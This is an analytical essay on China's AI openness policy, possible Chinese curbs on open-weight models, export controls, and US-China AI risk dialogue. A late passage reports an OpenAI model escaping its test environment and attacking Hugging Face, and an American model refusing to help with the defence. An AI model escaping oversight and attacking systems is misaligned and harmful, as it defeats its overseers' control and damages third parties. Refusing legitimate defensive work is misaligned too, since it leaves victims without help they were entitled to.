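Loke puts openness "at the heart of all four". Openness here means a commitment to keep sharing the know-how, infrastructure and resources that others need to build, own and run AI. It covers more than open-weight models, whose future the essay treats as almost irrelevant. In Loke's reading, China's leaders think AI offers enough benefits for everyone and that openness is how it spreads and creates value. A government that believes this has little reason to care about a lead of a few months, so Loke sees the strategy as an implicit rejection of the arms race.

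In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster (2026) reads the same speech differently, giving Xi's second point as much weight as the first. The pairing follows an old formula of Xi's, in which development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. The Interim Measures also commit the state to equal emphasis on both. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. His reading seems to fit the text better, because Xi encouraged open source but also asked for new laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, none of which seems to centre on openness.

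Loke has better support for dating the strategy to 2018, when Washington imposed sanctions on the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. Within weeks of the ZTE sanctions, Xi told leading scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies. Chinese policymakers then debated which parts of the chip supply chain to move to China. They decided to make core technology domestically while keeping links with foreign sources of innovation, and the Biden administration's chip controls reinforced this approach. When DeepSeek-V3 attracted attention in late 2024 as a cheap alternative to closed American models, Beijing and its advisers made openness more central to AI policy. Loke cites articles in *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, that describe open source as central to China's strength in AI.

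Webster finds the phrase Xi used, "open source and openness", as early as China's 2017 AI development plan, a year before the ZTE sanctions. This supports Loke's claim that openness means more than open weights, since large language models did not yet exist. It also means that American pressure cannot have started the policy, although it probably made it much more attractive.

Cheung and Wang explain why China favours openness. The country is short of computing power, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's. Publishing a model's weights lets developers around the world improve the model and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to it. Open weights also serve security in Beijing's sense, because a ministry or an army can run the model offline on classified data and no supplier can cut it off. A manager at Zhipu gave a commercial reason,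 saying that American customers "just don't accept your API" (internet access to a model on the company's own servers), so a Chinese company has to win their trust by being open. Loke has called the strategy pragmatic and would accept much of this. But Loke also presents openness as a long-term orientation, and a policy that rests on a lack of chips and trust may not last if China gains either.

### Whether Washington is losing

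Loke argues that the United States is starting to lose on access, cost, appeal to developers and soft power because it is concentrating on its lead in frontier AI and on containing China. The evidence is strongest for developers. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on Qwen. Chinese open models are also cheaper to use than the leading American ones, and Graylin found that foreign demand had become the main source of growth for Chinese labs.

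Soft power is harder to assess, since a developer who downloads Qwen because it is free may have no feelings about China. Some people promoting openness in China also have aims beyond shared benefits. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that take Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer describes the popularity of Chinese open-source tools as a rare chance to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. Johanna Costigan, in the same forum, thinks the offer will appeal to countries without frontier labs, but doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity ahead of its political preferences. Costigan gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data to avoid relying on Chinese ones and is unlikely to get Beijing's help.

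Loke also says little about how much the American lead matters. Webster, citing Silicon Valley's estimate, puts the best open Chinese models roughly six months behind. Washington could tolerate losing on price if that lead proved decisive, so Loke's case depends on the argument about AGI in the Wire China essay.

### Will Beijing restrict open-weight models?

Loke expects Beijing to treat open-weight models much as it treated chatbots. It would prohibit clear misuse and "unchecked capabilities", leave room for developers who can show that they are careful, and keep exploring risk tiers, pre-release testing, disclosure, and post-release monitoring. Loke writes that the incentive for a blanket ban remains low if this balance holds. The forecast is contrary to other analysts' predictions of a ban, though Loke gives no date or probability.

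They had some reason to. In early July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The officials also raised the idea of making it an offence under the National Security Law to leak or steal AI technology. But later that month, the heads of the labs told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their models. Graylin thought the lab heads might not know about the plans, the government might be divided, or the planned restrictions might be narrower than the reports implied.

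Kimi K3 was an early test of China's preference for openness. Moonshot posted the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, and Beijing allowed the release. An analysis by the American and British governments found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. Webster suggests that officials think they can wait because, as long as Chinese models trail, the Americans will probably run into new dangers first, and China can block later releases. This reasoning becomes weaker as Chinese labs catch up.

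Schaefer expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Loke also expects testing and some prohibitions, so the two forecasts differ mainly in how much the rules will constrain companies.

China's commerce and science ministries gave the first detailed answer on 16 October 2026, when they proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan Ho-Him, 2026) reports that the draft could also restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size.

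The exemptions are wide. Foreigners could still use any Chinese model through a website, an app or an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public is exempt, including K3's weights. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, but Moonshot would probably still need a licence to post the weights of an equally large successor. The public had until 15 November to comment, and exporters had to register certain transfers in the meantime.

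Beijing proposed tiers and licences rather than a blanket ban, which so far supports Loke's view. The scheme resembles one that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, which combined light filing for basic models, security reviews and export controls for frontier models, and no open release for the most sensitive ones. The resemblance is partly coincidental, since China's export catalogue already sorts technologies into prohibited and restricted.

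The draft's motives fit Loke's account less well. Loke wrote about preventing misuse, and the commerce ministry mentioned systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. But parameter count is a crude measure of danger, and a government might want to keep a "world-leading" capability to itself for commercial reasons. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the party-run Global Times, quotes analysts who spoke of stopping the outflow of core technologies. Graylin warned in the summer that Beijing might copy the kind of restrictions it condemns in Washington, and it has now done so to some extent.

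Loke could fairly reply that openness was never only about weights, and that a country is still open if it keeps its APIs available and makes it easier for its companies to run computing centres abroad. But by a definition this broad, a country could place almost any restriction on weights and still count as open. The narrower claim, that Beijing will not ban open-weight models outright, is more useful because events could prove it wrong.

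Open releases could also decline without a ban. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, which Webster attributes to business strategy. Alibaba then published the weights of Qwen 3.8-Max but sought a share of revenue from other companies that host it. Schaefer notes that rising training costs make closed models more tempting.

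### What regulators mean by safety

Loke describes Beijing as balancing governance against development, but does not specify what kind of governance. Graylin's contacts and the China Media Project see official "safety" as largely about controlling information, and Graylin adds that regulators pay comparatively little attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. If they are right, China's record since 2023 shows that a government can censor chatbots without ruining its AI industry, but not that it can manage the risks of frontier models.

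The Interim Measures support much of this objection, and Loke concedes that they focus on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive content. The best reply is that official thinking has begun to change. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, pointed out in DigiChina's forum that Xi explicitly mentioned "loss of control" (失控) in his speech. He had applied the idea to future technologies in general in January 2026, but this was his first known mention of it as a risk of AI, and it was public.

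Xi also distinguished two kinds of risk, *neisheng* (内生) and *yansheng* (衍生). Loke translates them as "internal" and "external" to AI systems and sees an overlap with Western worries about misalignment and misuse. Arcesati and Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group prefer "inherent and secondary". Secondary risks could include lost jobs and social unrest as well as misuse, which would bring Xi's meaning closer to the party's usual concerns. Arcesati thinks the first term may reflect a worry that AI systems will behave unpredictably, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the AI safety community's concerns about alignment. An essay published in the party's top theory journal the day before the speech described human control as including the preservation of people's judgement and power in an age of AI.

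Lu gives a reason to expect the change to last. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI, and while Chinese models lagged, they could treat the dangers of the underlying models as distant. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, those dangers are closer, and a country that wants to lead on global rules has to address other countries' fears. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic and whether action will follow.

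Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference as Graylin, came away more impressed. He calls Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and reports a leading safety researcher's quip that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Graylin relied on what labs and people close to the regulators told him, and even he saw interest in loss of control growing at some safety institutions. Triolo was describing those institutions, above all Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is building tools to test frontier models and agents. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand to see a company's model before release, or that its results automatically affect regulatory approval.

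Officials outside the research institutes have since taken up the theme. Hengesbaugh recounts in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a "comprehensive security barrier" around AI in September 2026. A month later, the commerce ministry gave keeping AI under human control as one of its reasons for the export draft. The idea has thus moved from speeches into a proposed regulation, though one that would cover only exports.

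## Where the United States and China could cooperate on AI risks

Loke's third main position is that the United States and China can cooperate on some AI risks while remaining rivals. The most detailed evidence for it is in a paper Loke co-wrote. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares what governments and companies in the two countries had written about AI. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum and Lujain Ibrahim of the University of Oxford were the core contributors, and Loke and Jeffrey Ding were among the six other authors.

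The authors took encouragement from the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent unintended nuclear detonations during the Cold War. They argued that such cooperation usually begins with sustained dialogue, so they looked for subjects on which Americans and Chinese already had some common ground.

### Comparing American and Chinese documents

The authors collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They took the government texts from Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulations, and from Concordia AI's 2023 report. They added company white papers and the technical papers released with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read everything in the original. The authors left out local rules, court decisions, think-tank reports and international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

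They sorted the material using an adapted version of the taxonomy from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents at Georgetown University. AGORA classifies whole documents, but they labelled individual passages, sometimes with several labels each. They also added categories for dangerous capabilities and for the use of AI to improve safety. This gave them 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American.

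Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion. They graded it "strong" if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" if there was some agreement but also key differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence showed different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited user transparency; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
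| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and testbeds |

Privacy was the only major risk with weak overlap. The two countries agreed less about what to do than about what could go wrong.

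User transparency is an example of how the grading worked. The risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes transparency as the foundation of accountability. It defines transparency as the extent to which users can get information about an AI system and its outputs. TC260-003, a generative AI safety standard from China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), requires providers to disclose certain contextual information about their models. Chinese rules from 2021 also require services that recommend content to tell users how the recommendations work. The authors concluded that both countries mean much the same thing by transparency and graded the overlap as strong.

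The practical difference is larger than the grade suggests, because the NIST framework is voluntary for American companies, while Chinese providers have to show that they meet the standard when they register a service. The weak overlap on information disclosure suggests that the two countries agree users should know more but disagree about what companies should have to reveal.

Moderate overlap can hide even bigger differences. Both countries' documents mention chemical weapons, biological weapons and malware. But when the Chinese industry ministry's think tank tested models for help with hazardous chemicals, it treated this as a problem of illegal content, like gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon, compared with what they could already find on the internet. TC260 dropped a reference to chemical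 and biological weapons from a later draft of its standard. The American documents also covered persuasion, self-replication and escape from human oversight much more extensively.

The two countries have had similar registration requirements, but with different criteria. Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while China requires providers to register services of any size that could sway public opinion.

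### What the authors want the two countries to discuss

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend four sets of talks:

- Governments should discuss national security, including how to test models for dangerous capabilities, where to draw red lines, and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors such as skilled hackers.
- Standards bodies should discuss reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. These talks should cover only the safety of commercial products.
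- The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that works on tracing AI-generated content, should bring in Chinese companies or open separate talks with them.
- Scholars and scientists in unofficial dialogues should take up newer ideas, such as computing thresholds, model registration and the use of AI to evaluate other AI systems.

The standards talks look easiest, since companies that sell abroad benefit from common standards anyway. The government talks matter most but start from less agreement, with only moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities and evaluations.

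China's policy of openness would also complicate talks on non-state actors. American and Chinese documents both stress protecting model weights from theft, but a hacker doesn't need to steal the many Chinese models whose weights are already public. Loke defends openness and wants coordination on misuse, but has not explained how to reconcile the two. The prohibitions Loke expects from Beijing would help if officials caught dangerous capabilities before models were released.

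### Whether shared wording shows shared interests

The evidence is more lopsided than the document counts show. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order. Nearly half of the Chinese quotations came from companies, so the study often compares Biden's order with Chinese corporate white papers. On licensing and new institutions, it also relies on draft AI laws by Chinese scholars, which the government has not adopted.

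The authors did not formally measure agreement between coders, so it is hard to know whether another team would have assigned the same grades. This matters most for the "moderate" grade, which ranges from near-agreement on watermarking to very different approaches to weapons.

Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, after the authors had finished their analysis. They replied that American policy on chip controls and standards bodies had been fairly continuous across administrations, as had a limited willingness to talk to Beijing. That claim has held up reasonably well. But the order itself contained much of the American policy on evaluations and registration that overlapped with China's, and the study cannot show how much of that policy survived.

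Leaving out international declarations was sensible, because governments often sign vague texts to please each other. But it also excluded some direct evidence of agreement, including the Bletchley Declaration and a 2024 United Nations resolution on AI that both countries supported.

The bigger difficulty is that the United States and China can share a goal without needing to cooperate on it. Both want reliable AI, for example, and each can build it alone. They need to cooperate when a failure in one country can hurt the other, such as when terrorists use a Chinese model to attack Americans or an American system escapes and attacks Chinese computers. The study does not sort risks this way, and the authors acknowledge that dialogue may not be most valuable where the two countries have common ground.

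On some topics, the two countries use the same words but have conflicting interests. Both worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks, but one of the American documents is an order restricting investment in "countries of concern", a category that includes China, and the US government is worried partly about China's own cyber capability. The study is much more useful for identifying where negotiators could start without arguing over definitions than for predicting what either government would agree to.

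### How Loke's case changed

In an essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued that China had "a strong appetite for cooperation on risks, including with the United States". They cited a new Chinese safety association and the AI Governance Action Plan that Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025, which called for global solidarity and common technical standards. This evidence shows that Beijing wanted to appear cooperative, but not what it would give up, since calling for solidarity requires no concessions. They acknowledged American objections, including to political censorship in Chinese models and to Chinese companies' influence on international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

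Loke's 2026 essay, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, argues more carefully, relying less on China's appetite for cooperation and more on both countries' interests. Loke writes that the two countries, as the leading AI powers, "have the most to lose" from unsafe AI, and calls for "selective coordination" on the frontier risks they share. Loke sees common ground on loss of control and misuse in Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference. Common interest is a better foundation for cooperation because governments that distrust each other can still act on it. But Loke does not say which officials should coordinate or what they should exchange.

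Loke's example is an incident from that summer, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An American proprietary model refused requests to help with the defence, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, helped instead. Loke says this undercuts the idea that AI development is a zero-sum contest. The defence is an argument for open weights, since nobody had to ask Beijing for help. The attack is better support for Loke's view, because a model that escapes from an American lab could attack computers in China too, and Beijing would want to hear about it quickly.

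### CnAISDA and WAICO

The safety association that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cited is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Leading Chinese scientists and policy experts launched it in February 2025, with government support, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Its first proposals included international cooperation to prevent "substantial AI risks" and more work to build safety capacity around the world.

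Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection as Loke, notes that CnAISDA is a network of organisations and that the Chinese government often spreads responsibility for strategic technologies in this way. He therefore thinks foreign observers, who had long asked where China's AI safety institute was, were asking the wrong question. He also sees a division of labour between Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has testing tools, and institutes in Beijing that work out which risks to test for and what international standards should look like. One of these institutes, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, studies autonomous agents and existential risks.

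This is good evidence that American scientists would have competent people to talk to in China. A network is less convenient for negotiators, because they need to know who can make commitments on China's behalf.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has more formal authority but less to do with frontier risks. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. WAICO is based in Shanghai and concentrates on infrastructure and training for developing countries. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, as well as cooperation centres with Southeast Asian countries and the African Union.

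WAICO's founders signed the agreement less than two weeks after the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. One interpretation is that China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the UN agrees on anything binding. Another is that WAICO's programmes complement a UN fund that would also pay for skills, data and computing power. Graylin thinks the first interpretation is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO does, and recommends that Western countries seek observer status. WAICO shows that China will invest in international AI institutions, but it provides little evidence about cooperation with the United States, which is not a founding member.

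### The sceptics' case

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, regards Beijing's AI diplomacy as self-serving. Graylin's account of what his Chinese contacts asked for in Shanghai gives this view some support. They most often asked for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Several argued that American chip restrictions make AI less safe because labs short of computing power test less thoroughly. That may be true, but the argument also serves their interest in getting more chips.

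As Graylin puts the sceptical case, each of these openings would require large concessions from Washington and small ones from Beijing. Taking companies off the lists would give China real capability in return for goodwill. Joint work on "safety" could make Chinese censorship look respectable, and WAICO could spread Chinese standards under a multilateral label.

Graylin accepts much of this account of Beijing's motives but still favours cooperation. He judges an arrangement by whether it improves on the present and gives each side a new way to check on the other. He suggests removing a few companies from the lists on a trial basis, adopting a common vocabulary for AI incidents, and creating a set of safety tests that both countries recognise. As a precedent, he cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed even though they "expected to remain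 adversaries". His case is convincing for the vocabulary and the tests, which require neither side to give up much. It is less convincing for the lists, because Washington could put a company back on them but could not recover technology that the company had already bought.

Graylin also doubts that Beijing will cooperate on loss of control, which is half of the cooperation Loke hopes for. He expects Beijing to be more receptive to proposals about criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Chinese leaders have talked about human control much more since he wrote, which makes his doubt less persuasive than it was in the summer, though this talk does not yet amount to cooperation.

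Some of the barriers to cooperation come from the United States. It put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations. The international network of AI safety institutes did not include Chinese institutions. Graylin's contacts in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word. He thinks the most basic problem is that the United States has neither officials equipped to run a technical arrangement with China nor a political coalition that would sustain one.

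### What the official talks have produced

The two governments discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, and Biden and Xi agreed that year to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. Talks resumed under Trump. After his May 2026 visit to Beijing, specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the newly announced channels for dialogue were. In September, officials held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

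Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that Washington's uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and Beijing's uses "AI", although the White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term.

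The agreement was modest. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement, and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the meetings began. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

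On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use their next dialogue, in Shenzhen, to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended something similar for government talks. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

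Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would be the most important result of the year's diplomacy, and its subject falls outside the study's categories. But the agreement's scope is vague. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations. The official Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement.

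Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Chinese labs rely heavily on these data centres, so the new limits could hurt them badly. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent himself called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

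None of this rules out the selective coordination that Loke wants, since an incident channel is useful because the two sides distrust each other. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If they name the agencies that will run the channel and say which incidents each side must report, the channel will have a chance of working the next time a model escapes.
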